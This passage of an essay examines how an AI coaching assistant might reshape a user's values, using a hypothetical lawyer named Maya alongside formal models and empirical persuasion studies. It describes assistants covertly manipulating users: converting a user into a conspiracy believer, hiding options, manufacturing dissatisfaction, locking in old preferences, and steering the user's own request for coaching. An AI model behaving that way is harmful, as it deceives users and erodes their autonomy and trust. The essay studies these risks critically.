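| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

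Influencing Bob with the videos scores higher than inaction when 90 × *h* is more than 200, so with three or more steps. His objection counts only once, because after the first step he believes the videos and no longer objects. If each Bob scored all three steps, ordinary Bob would give the videos −300 and inaction 30, while believing Bob would give the videos 300 and inaction −300, so no policy is best for both.

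Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about a person with two possible states of mind, where the AI can move her from one to the other but not back, and chance plays no part. If her long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that serves her current self will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. The loss from changing her happens once, but the gain recurs at every step. Say Maya scores her weeks at 5 while she is ambitious and 6 once she is content, and persuading her takes 20 points off her total. After 20 contented weeks, she has made up the loss. The same arithmetic would favor making her *more* ambitious if ambitious people scored their weeks higher.

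Someone might reply that if Bob really minded, he would score the first videos far below −100, since he could foresee spending years as a believer. But believing Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could outbid each other forever. Adding their scores also assumes that 100 points means the same to both, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

Maximizing the total can even go against a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another example, she at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after the AI has influenced her she scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. But doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person scores everything higher. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect her judgment when all her selves share it.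 That seems right, at least if nobody asked the assistant to make her more cheerful, though one could say that she is better off being so easily pleased.

The appendix uses Bob's numbers again in an example about exercise. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energized Diana scores it at +100, even for times when she will be tired. Many readers who want the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so a rule that considers only the states, actions and scores has to treat them the same way. A fuller description might distinguish them, although Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to get all the relevant information from people. Maya's partners might think her case is like Bob's, while her sister might think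 it is like Diana's.

### Five instructions Maya could give

Five of the eight rules correspond to instructions that Maya might give. Let *R*(θ, *t*) be the score that Maya, in state of mind θ, would give to what happens at step *t*. Her state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end. If outcomes depend on chance, the assistant maximizes the expected total.

The last column of the table adds an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he did become a poet, he wouldn't be able to stand living as one.

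| Maya's instruction | What the assistant looks for | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve me as I am now | Highest sum of *R*(θₜ, *t*) over all steps | It makes him a believer | It leaves him alone |
| Serve me as I was when I signed | Highest sum of *R*(θ₀, *t*) | It leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he started as one | It makes him a poet |
| Serve me as I will be at the end | Highest sum of *R*(θₕ, *t*) | It makes him a believer | It makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
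| Serve me as I would have become without you | Highest sum of *R*(θ, *t*), with each θ weighted by its probability at step *t* under inaction | It leaves him alone | It makes him a poet |
| Act only where all my selves agree | A policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without costing another | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone |

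Bob's case shows that an instruction to serve Maya as she is now, though respectful-sounding, rewards the assistant for turning her into someone easier to satisfy. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long horizon come close to following this rule, because each click records what the user wants at that moment.

"As I was when I signed" is the closest of the five to a Ulysses contract. The assistant gains nothing by changing Maya's preferences, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can still hold her to her old ones, an effect they call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes the conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos and will convert him again if he stops believing. Updating its record of his preferences from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more of the same videos while he still believes.

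An assistant can lock in a person's preferences without persuading her, by keeping her away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whatever they do, and a robot helps a player who cares about delivering plates but not about handling onions. If she thought of putting an onion in a pot, a robot that served her original preferences would block her way, because she might find that she likes it. Maya's assistant could similarly leave an interesting trial off her Friday agenda, without lying to her, in case the trial revived her ambition.

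Derek's case shows that the same instruction can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to protect. The assistant makes him a poet because he wanted that at the start, and it keeps him one even though he now scores every step at −10. The recommendation would be the same if his misery were ten times worse, because the rule ignores the scores he gives as a poet.

Maya's case adds a difficulty because her January self still valued promotion but wanted to value it less. An assistant that scores outcomes by what she valued might help her become a partner, while one that scores its own actions by what she asked for would coach her to care less about promotion. This model can represent a meta-preference only indirectly, as a high score for the AI's actions, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation.

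People often understand what they wanted only afterward, which is a reason to serve Maya as she will be at the end. But the assistant can affect who a person is by then. Even with a horizon of one step, it would show Bob the videos, because he would end up a believer and score them at 100, compared with 10 if it had done nothing. It keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he is ambitious again at the end and admires the poems.

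Maya's coach might follow a version of this rule without her choosing it. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare finished replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Carroll and colleagues liken this to serving the final self, because the person judges a reply after it has affected her. She may then prefer a reply because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or leaves something out. The comparison relies on a simplified account of training, but it fits the sycophancy that Anthropic measured in Claude's advice.

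"As I would have become without you" allows for growth, so it doesn't hold Maya to what she wanted in January. It fails for Derek because, left alone, he would have gone on longing to be a poet, and the assistant acts on that longing. It could fail Maya in the opposite way. If she would have stayed ambitious without coaching, the assistant would judge every step by her ambitious preferences and may have no reason to give her the help she asked for. Nobody can observe the Maya who was never coached, so the assistant would have to guess what she wants.

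A stricter version lets the assistant serve her current self only through policies that leave her states of mind to develop exactly as they would have if the assistant had done nothing. That rules out value coaching and may rule out habit coaching too, since months of leaving at half past six can change what a person enjoys. In most of the paper's examples, this version permits only doing nothing.

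Carroll and colleagues designed the last instruction to allow some influence without deciding which self is right. They call it ParetoUD, for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each of Taylor's possible selves thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

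Maya's ambitious self and her contented self would probably agree that she is better off if the assistant drafts her handover notes and stops her answering non-urgent emails at midnight. They disagree about promotion, so the rule doesn't let the assistant do anything about it, just as it doesn't allow nudging Diana. The rule also counts every state of mind that some policy could bring about, even if the assistant never follows that policy. So a workaholic Maya whom only a terrible coach would produce could veto something that the actual Maya would always have liked. The other seven rules are too permissive, because each can recommend a policy that leaves some self worse off than if the AI didn't exist.

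Two of the eight rules remain. The first has the assistant plan only one step ahead, so that it never tries to change Maya for a later gain. But some influence brings an immediate gain. A system that plans this way will recommend clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for that reason. The second rule lets Maya name one self as the right judge, such as the person she would be if she knew more and thought more clearly. That works if she names the right one, but then she has already answered the question the rule was supposed to settle.

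### Giving every self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In those terms, some of Maya's instructions put all the weight on one self. "As I was when I signed" puts it on her January self, and "as I will be at the end" puts it on her last self.

Suppose Maya asks the assistant in March to stop coaching her. Her January self scores continuing at 8 and stopping at −4, while her March self scores continuing at −6 and stopping at 6. Her June self depends on the choice. If the coaching continues, she will be contented in June and score continuing at 5. If it stops, she will still be ambitious and score stopping at 4. With equal weights, continuing averages 2.3 and stopping averages 2, so the assistant should continue, by a narrow margin. If her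 March self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, continuing averages 0.25 and stopping averages 3, so it should stop.

This explains how an old wish can count without being decisive. Maya may owe something to the self who gave up two years of weekends for a qualification, and almost nothing to the nine-year-old who planned to be a vet. But January Maya and March Maya will disagree about the weights as much as they did about the coaching. The weighted average also requires all the scores to be on one scale, as the sums in Bob's case did. And an assistant that does the averaging can still raise the average by turning Maya into someone who scores generously in June.

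### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the best policy for a person whose preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic. People often help friends through changes of heart without a theory of how to do it, and the friends usually find the help acceptable. Friends can ask why someone has changed her mind, and none of the formulas in the table includes that step. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) bases a proposal for AI advisors on that kind of conversation.

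Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, wants advisors that help each user live by her own values rather than a built-in creed such as Calvinism or utilitarianism. The advisor would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice that narrows the gap. Both models have to be open to revision because, as Giubilini and colleagues argued in 2024, people's ideas of who they want to be rarely stay the same. This creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that holds to the values the user started with risks ignoring a real change, while one that adjusts to whatever she professes now risks indulging every lapse and whim.

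Suppose the assistant reminds Maya in March that she hopes to care less about promotion, and she answers, "That isn't me." Lang sees three possible explanations:

- **The assistant has misread her.** She never had this hope, or not in the form it recorded.
- **She has changed.** The record was accurate in January, and it is now out of date.
- **She is buckling.** She still has the hope, but she denies it because living up to it is hard, or because she doesn't know herself well.

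"I never wanted that" suggests that a person's preference was misread, and "I don't want that anymore" suggests that it changed, but someone giving in under strain might say either. She might also go from "I can't bear this" to "this was never worth doing" without noticing the shift. Lang thinks an advisor should be suspicious of that shift, because the things people care about often feel intolerably demanding when they require sacrifice. But a person can also learn from the sacrifice that she doesn't hold the value she thought she did.

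To tell these cases apart, Lang borrows from Callard's account of weakness of will. Some conflicts are only about opportunity. If Maya wants to see her sister and hear a concert on the same night, she could enjoy both on different nights, and she mainly needs help choosing. Other conflicts are between opposing ways of valuing the same thing. When Maya sees promotion as worth years of effort, she can't at the same time see it as trivial, so weighing the reasons won't easily settle the conflict. In such cases, Lang would have the advisor default to supporting the outlook Maya endorses on reflection, while letting her challenge it. That default can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but the outlook he acts on is better than the one he endorses. Maya's late nights in March might likewise be the start of a better idea of what her work is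 for.

Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user must give each other reasons. The advisor presumes that a value persists unless something has changed. Maya needn't defend her new value, only her claim that she now holds it, and she has to explain more if the change is sudden, large and apparently unprompted. The advisor must be able to say why it doubts her. It might ask whether she ever wanted to care less, what she felt when it reminded her, and how this month differs from earlier bad months that she got through. Feeling that she had betrayed herself would suggest a lapse, and finding the old hope foreign would suggest a real change, though Lang treats neither as proof. The advisor never overrules her decision, but it won't change its picture of her without support.

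This approach makes better use of Maya's answers than the formulas do, because two people can give the same scores for very different reasons. But it favors people who argue well, such as lawyers, and an advisor could hold people to their old values for longer if they find it hard to put their feelings into words. Lang leaves the case of people with little insight into themselves, or little capacity for long discussion, to future work.

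When the evidence is inconclusive, Lang would have the advisor leave its models as they are and wait. Waiting is harmless if the advisor only gives advice, but a coach that continues value coaching while it waits keeps changing the person whose testimony it is waiting for. Maya's assistant should therefore pause the coaching while it withholds judgment.

Co-reasoning doesn't remove the assistant's influence either. Lang calls this the Interference Problem and notes that people often trust machines too much. If Maya believes the assistant knows her better than she does, she may accept a false description of herself and then change to match it. Lang suggests that advisors should by default influence people as little as they can, stating facts plainly and using other methods only if users choose them. This default does little to protect Maya, because she has asked for more influence.

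### Judging the path

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would focus on how a person moves from one self to the next rather than on finding the right self. Drawing on psychology and economics, they describe preferences as layered, changing, and partly formed through interaction. The layers run from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. On this view, some of Maya's selves seem less opposed. In January she was thinking about what her life is for, and on the Tuesday before a hearing she wants her account unlocked, but she can hold both attitudes at once. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, define a state of mind so broadly that her passing wants and lasting values go into a single score.

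Asking people what they want can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. They also cite evidence that choosing something can make a person value it more, especially if her preference was initially weak or uncertain. If the assistant asks Maya every Friday whether she would rather have the evening or the case, she may come to prefer whichever she picked the first time. Carroll and colleagues assume for simplicity that the AI already knows every self's scores. An assistant that had to find them out would influence Maya before it had any scores to maximize.

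Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern how AI systems affect the development of people's values, and they name five conditions that the development should meet. It should be coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty. In Maya's case we might ask:

- whether her June values make sense as a development of her January ones
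- whether she approves of them when she thinks it over
- whether they rest on an accurate picture of what partners' lives are like
- whether the assistant kept to limits on how it could influence her
- whether she can still change course if she turns out to be wrong

These conditions would permit the open Friday talks, which a rule against all influence would forbid, and would exclude the hidden filter on Maya's inbox. They still require some choice between selves. "Reflectively endorsed" has to specify when, since Maya might endorse the change in June but not in March, and later approval is weak evidence when the coaching may have produced it. Coherence tends to favor the earlier self, but someone who walks out of a cult may be right to change her values abruptly. Kanwal and Tran treat the whole matter as a control problem, so somebody also has to decide which paths are acceptable, and a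 company that sells coaching would not be a neutral judge.

Maya can act on the last condition without settling whose approval counts. The assistant could keep her eligible for next year's promotion round, so that she can still become a partner if she later wants to. If she turns out to be content without promotion, she will have done little more than some unneeded paperwork. But she would think about promotion whenever a form came due, which would make it harder to stop caring about it.

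## What if the AI also shaped the decision to authorize it?

Maya's request in January seemed to be her own idea. Suppose that in June she searches the assistant's logs to see where the idea came from. The first mention is from 9 December, when she asked the assistant to move a dentist's appointment. It moved the appointment and added that she seemed to care too much about promotion. "Ha, maybe," she wrote back. The subject came up five more times before January, and the assistant raised it four of those times.

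Maya can't tell from this how much of the January request was hers. A system can help shape someone's decision to authorize it by giving her information, choosing which options she sees, supplying the words she uses to describe her problem, or causing the dissatisfaction that makes her want a change. The table gives a possible December log for each.

| What the assistant did | What the log contains | What came from Maya |
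|---|---|---|
| Gave information | A count showing that she got home after nine on 23 of the last 40 working days | The judgment that this was bad, and that her ambition was the reason |
| Chose her options | Three suggestions when she says she is worn out: a week's leave, a meditation course, or coaching to care less about promotion | The choice among the three |
| Supplied the terms | "You care too much about promotion," in reply to "I'm tired and I never see my sister" | The tiredness, and missing her sister |
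| Produced the dissatisfaction | In November she says she likes her life. The assistant asks about missed dinners every few days until she says she doesn't | The request itself |

The rows run roughly from least to most worrying, but the assistant could do any of these things openly or covertly. If it told Maya that it kept asking about dinners because it thought she would be happier working less, she could argue with it. If it counted only her worst weeks without telling her, she couldn't properly assess the information it gave her.

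### Facts and options

Facts can strongly influence a person when somebody else decides which ones she hears and how many, even if the influence isn't covert by Colburn's test. The count passes that test because Maya can check it against her calendar, and learning that it set her thinking gives her no reason to withdraw her request.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems were instructed to persuade by giving information. In the first two experiments, they moved people by 13.9 points on average, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international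 competitions moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practicing against the AI that had beaten them.

The systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a version limited to human message lengths and typing speeds made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. Giving someone one true count of their late nights is very different, but an assistant that answered every remark about work with several paragraphs on burnout, divorce and partners' hours would come closer to what these systems did.

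People don't accept everything an AI system tells them. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Maya might therefore have noticed a poor argument in December, but she would have found it harder to notice that all the good arguments were on one side.

The options on offer can also shape the decision. All three suggestions in the table focus on changing Maya. She could also have asked for a second associate, moved to a team without a six o'clock call, or looked for a job at another firm. She preferred coaching to leave and meditation, but that is weak evidence that she would have chosen it from a longer list.

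An assistant can narrow what a person considers just by taking her side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who received advice from a sycophantic model became less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet participants rated its replies more highly than those of a less agreeable model, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. If Maya had complained to such a model about a partner's demands, it might have agreed with her without asking whether she had told him they were too much.

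### Words and wishes

The words the assistant uses to describe Maya's problem affect what she thinks about next. "I'm tired and I never see my sister" could describe the effects of an understaffed team, an impossible client or grief for their parents. When the assistant says "You care too much about promotion", it picks one explanation and also makes a judgment, since "too much" assumes there is a right amount. By January Maya was using the phrase herself, and her request was a response to it.

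In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favored one side. They were more likely than a comparison group to take that side, both in their posts and when researchers later asked for their own opinions. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it went against them.

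Other people ask the AI to make the judgment for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations that could distort value judgments were those in which the user handed moral questions over to the assistant, for example by asking whether she was a good person. Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Counting moderate cases too, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

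In the conversations about value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely disputed it, whereas in her first exchange Maya had asked only for a new dentist's appointment. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the December sample in which someone's value judgment had demonstrably become distorted. But they looked at each conversation in isolation and could recognize a distortion only if the user revealed it, for example by expressing regret. Someone like Maya in June, who is pleased with how she has changed, would have no regret to express.

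*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of AI-suggested goals. Around New Year, 470 US adults who hadn't yet made resolutions wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own, while the other half retyped, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection. The AI's goals were more specific and measurable, scoring 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist against 3.70 for the self-written goals. But people felt much less ownership of the AI's goals (4.19 out of 7, against 6.22) and were less committed to them. Of the 332 who returned two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47% of those given AI-written goals.

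This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that people don't readily adopt a goal just because a system has phrased it well. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, an earlier experiment with five chatbots, also supports this. The chatbots made goals more specific but didn't make people more committed overall, perhaps because the more elaborate help left them feeling less in control. Or people may have come to see what their goals would involve, which would be a good result even if it made them hesitate.

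However, the people in Chi's experiment knew that an AI had written their goals, whereas Maya had come to think of hers as her own. Chi and colleagues found that people's sense of ownership of their goals explained about a third of the difference in what they did. If so, a company whose coaching works only when customers follow through has a reason to let them believe that the idea was theirs.

In the last row of the table, the assistant would have changed what Maya wanted before she asked it to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried something like this with 53 people, mostly in their early twenties. Participants rated how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions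 to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality. Among the 47 who returned, the average rating of the acts the first chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but they infer this from participants finding the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. Someone might notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

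An assistant may not need secret instructions to shift a user's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their own values. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner, while the rest read a fixed AI reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward values that concern oneself more than others. In the theory behind the questionnaire, these include achievement, so such a conversation could as easily have made Maya more ambitious.

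Temporary shifts can still matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity kept the money from the first donation. Likewise, if Maya signs up for six months of coaching in January because of an idea that would have faded by February, the results can last.

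These researchers tested parts of what happened to Maya, but not the whole sequence. Hackenburg's participants changed their opinions about public policy, and Teng's judged how strangers had behaved. Chi's were given goals without having asked anyone to change what they cared about. None of the researchers observed an AI system make someone dissatisfied with her own values, saw her ask it to change them, and found out whether she would have asked anyway.

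### Why the January request needs support of its own

Maya had a good answer for the friend who asked whether her new values were really hers, which was that she had asked for the change. The December log weakens that answer as follows:

1. Maya's approval in June is weak evidence that her new values are her own, because the coaching shaped it.
2. Her January request is better evidence, because she made it before the coaching began.
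3. It is good evidence only insofar as it expressed her own judgment about what to care about.
4. The assistant helped to produce that judgment.
5. So the request can't do much to support her new values until something else supports the request.
6. Her opinion of the request in June can't do this, because the coaching shaped that opinion too. An earlier request might do it, but she made none, and if she had, the assistant might have prompted that one as well.

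The fourth step comes in degrees. If the assistant only gave Maya an accurate count, most of the judgment was still hers and the problem is slight. But if it caused her dissatisfaction, her request may be little more than a result of its influence.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change of values is authentic only if the person can in principle become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. Maya meets this condition because the log exists and she has read it. But she read it in June, when she was already judging the change by the values it had given her.

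Mele's conditions also give a less favorable result than before. Maya's wish to want promotion less may no longer count in her favor if it came from a hidden campaign in December. It is less clear whether the fact that she arranged the coaching still counts, since she did so even if somebody maneuvered her into it.

Her other request is much safer. If the assistant also suggested getting home by seven, it hardly matters where the idea came from, because she can still judge the result by values the assistant didn't influence.

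### Every wish comes from somewhere

Someone might reply that nobody meets this requirement. The firm spent ten years teaching Maya to want promotion, and before that her parents taught her to work hard. If her request counts only when she authorized whatever produced it, we have to ask what produced that authorization, and so on without end. Cyr made a similar point about character, which nobody chooses from scratch. On this view, Maya has merely seen one of the many causes of her wishes in the December log, and she shouldn't be alarmed because this one left a record.

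The reply defeats the view that a request must have no outside causes. But it would also excuse a salesman who hypnotized his customers before they signed, since their wishes already had outside causes before they met him. Most people in their position would still want a refund.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about designing safe AI systems, offers an explanation of why the two cases feel different. When someone acts, people intuitively trace the causes back until they reach somebody's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the press back to Bob. The post objects that this treats a will as having no causes of its own, which is not how brains work. It also argues that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. In June Maya likes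 the influence the AI had on her, so she will probably remember December as good advice. Carter's objection to consent produced by an intervention applies to that memory too.

A narrower requirement avoids the regress. Maya's request should have some support that doesn't come from the party it empowers, even if outside causes shaped it. Her parents and sister also shaped what she wants, but the January request gave the assistant, not them, the power to change her values. If Maya had told her sister in October that she was tired of chasing the partnership, that would be independent support, and the assistant's remark in December would matter much less. If she never had such a thought until the assistant suggested it, her request has no independent support.

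This demand still doesn't specify how much support is enough. She also has to recognize independent support, which is harder if she discussed the October conversation with the assistant afterward and now remembers it in the assistant's words.

### Would she have agreed if she had known?

The next reply depends on whether Maya would still have made the request if she had known the truth, rather than on where the request came from. Suppose that in January the assistant had shown her the December log and told her that it had raised the subject first, what it had left out, and why. If she would still have gone ahead, the assistant's influence seems not to matter.

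The test works well for the first two rows of the table. She wouldn't mind learning that the assistant had counted her late nights, but if she had been told that it left out the option of a second associate, she might well have asked for one. The test also captures her preferences about how her preferences change. She might agree that she cares too much about promotion and still refuse a coach that had spent a month softening her up.

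The test fails for the last row because learning about an influence doesn't undo it. By January Maya is unhappy about her missed dinners, and when she learns that the AI made her unhappy, she may well thank it for helping her see the problem. Teng and colleagues cite a recent study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. If a warning in advance doesn't reliably protect people, an explanation afterward may protect them even less.

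Asking instead what Maya would approve if she knew everything, had plenty of time and was under no pressure may not avoid the problem. As Franklin and colleagues argued, the choice of ideal conditions itself reflects preferences, and the assistant might have shaped those too. If it had spent December telling her that she is most herself in quiet weeks, she would pick a quiet week as the time to judge, when she would be likely to approve the coaching.

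Hypothetical consent is also weaker than actual consent. A surgeon who operates without asking can't make that right by showing that the patient would have agreed. Maya's position is better than the patient's because she did agree, but she agreed to a plan that she thought was her own. Someone also has to predict what she would have said. The assistant has the most information about her, but its own conduct is in question.

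### What would she have wanted without it?

We could ask what Maya would have wanted in January if the assistant had only moved the dentist's appointment. If she would have asked for coaching anyway, the December remark made no difference to her decision. This test applies the inaction baseline, which we earlier applied to the coaching, to the decision to authorize it.

The researcher Max Harms proposed a rule of this kind in a 2024 essay that *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* discusses. He didn't know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, so as a stopgap he suggested penalizing an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He conceded that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* argues that the difficulty is worse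 than he allows, because true information also changes what people want. Suppose Maya would never have asked for coaching if the assistant hadn't told her that most partners at her firm work weekends. The preference she would have had without knowing this isn't more truly hers.

Maya would still have been influenced without the assistant. She would have spent December at a firm that rewards ambition, among colleagues who were all competing for the same few places. Like the wife in Friedman's example, she might have gone on wanting what people around her had taught her to want. We can use the baseline to identify which influences were the assistant's, but not to judge whether the others were any better.

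Even with a perfect experiment, Maya couldn't know whether she would have asked for value coaching without the assistant's suggestion. Suppose the company behind the assistant withheld the December suggestion from a random half of a large group of similar lawyers. By the end of January, 2% of that half had asked for value coaching, compared with 6% of those who received the suggestion. If the suggestion put no one off asking, a third of those who asked after receiving it would have asked anyway. Maya would then know only that her chance of being one of them was about one in three, however much more data of this kind she had.

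Suppose instead that Maya has talked to an assistant like this since she was fifteen. It helped her choose law over teaching, rewrote her application to the firm, and talked her through her first bad appraisal. Nobody can remove its influence and see what preferences remain, because without it she might not be a lawyer, and might never have had to ask whether she cares too much about promotion. There may be an answer to what she would have wanted as a teacher, just as there may be one to what she would want if she had grown up in another country, but neither has any obvious authority over the actual Maya.

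Turning the assistant off for three months would remove any pressure it is putting on her now, so it would be useful to know what she wants after that. But it wouldn't restore the baseline, because she would still have spent twenty years with the assistant. Her old diaries would also help, unless the assistant helped her write them. Buijsman and colleagues worry about the same problem across whole populations, and ask how anyone could determine which values are authentic after large-scale manipulation. They also expect people to resist recovering their old values, because by then they will hold new, conflicting ones.

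### What if her sister had said it?

Suppose the assistant had kept quiet and Maya's sister had told her over dinner on 9 December that she cared too much about promotion. Her sister says it again, more bluntly, at Christmas, and in January Maya asks a therapist for help. We would still consider her request her own. Friends select facts, forget to mention options, use loaded phrases and make us dissatisfied with our lives, and we are often grateful. Therapists and novelists do this too. If we accept it from them, why not from an assistant?

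The objection shows that none of the four kinds of involvement is wrong in itself. But the assistant's position differs from the sister's in several ways that affect how strong the request is as evidence.

The most important difference is that Maya's assistant diagnosed the problem, proposed itself as the remedy and received the permission. The sister made the suggestion but the therapist did the work, so if the sister was wrong, the therapist had a chance to notice and no reason to protect her mistake. Professionals sometimes play both parts, as when a dentist recommends a crown and then fits it. Sharma and colleagues make this point about doctors, who control access to prescriptions and also shape how patients understand their health. Doctors can exploit that position, which is partly why medicine gives them ethical training and treats patients' autonomy as a central principle. Maya can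 also get a second opinion about a crown, and the crown won't change her view of dentists, whereas the coaching changes the values she would use to decide whether she should have agreed to it.

The sister also has an aim, which is to see more of Maya, but Maya knows this and can discount her advice accordingly. One proposal for separating counsel from manipulation is that a counselor should inform a person without caring what she ends up wanting. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* finds this attractive but objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that what people believe is closely connected to what they want. This is a fair objection to complete indifference, but it doesn't apply to a much narrower kind. The assistant could care whether Maya understands her situation and be indifferent to whether she signs up for coaching.

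The assistant can also predict Maya's behavior better than most friends could. It sees her calendar and her email, so it could raise the subject an hour after she cancels dinner with her sister, which a book couldn't do. Buijsman and colleagues cite an argument by Kidd and Birhane that people are especially open to influence when they are curious and uncertain, which is often when they turn to an AI system. In the extreme case, the assistant would know that a certain remark on 9 December would lead her to ask for coaching in January. Making that remark would then be close to making the request itself.

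Current systems are probably far from that. In the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice, giving the chatbot people's personal details made only a small difference. The advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured seems to have come from the amount of information rather than knowledge of the listener. They note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that someone's friends or doctor might do better. Maya's sister may therefore still be more persuasive than any system the firm could license.

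Unlike her sister, a company that sells coaching by subscription gains when Maya decides that she needs it, whether or not anyone there intended the December remark. Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than the rest. Developers use ratings like these in training, so they could be rewarding this behavior without noticing. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, scores from a model that Anthropic had trained to rate replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favored nor penalized replies of this kind.

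People who approve of an AI now can also form a habit of returning to it, and those who trusted the sycophantic model said they would return. Whether such habits do harm is less certain. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. In their updated report, the assignments made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been doing worse already.

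A developer's choices can steer people even when the developer has nothing to sell them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17% used it. Over the following months, diagnostic testing remained 1.6 percentage points higher among patients with access than among those without, while an initial drop in prescriptions faded. The researchers attribute the direction of these changes to defensive guardrails from the chatbot's training, and note that what a developer optimizes for may not match a health system's aims. Similarly, an assistant trained to be careful about stress might recommend less work to almost everyone who mentions being tired.

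Maya's firm might have an interest too. If it has thirty senior lawyers and room for four new partners, it would be convenient if most of the thirty came to care less about promotion around the time of the vote. The firm could bring this about without ordering it, by choosing the assistant whose users complained least.

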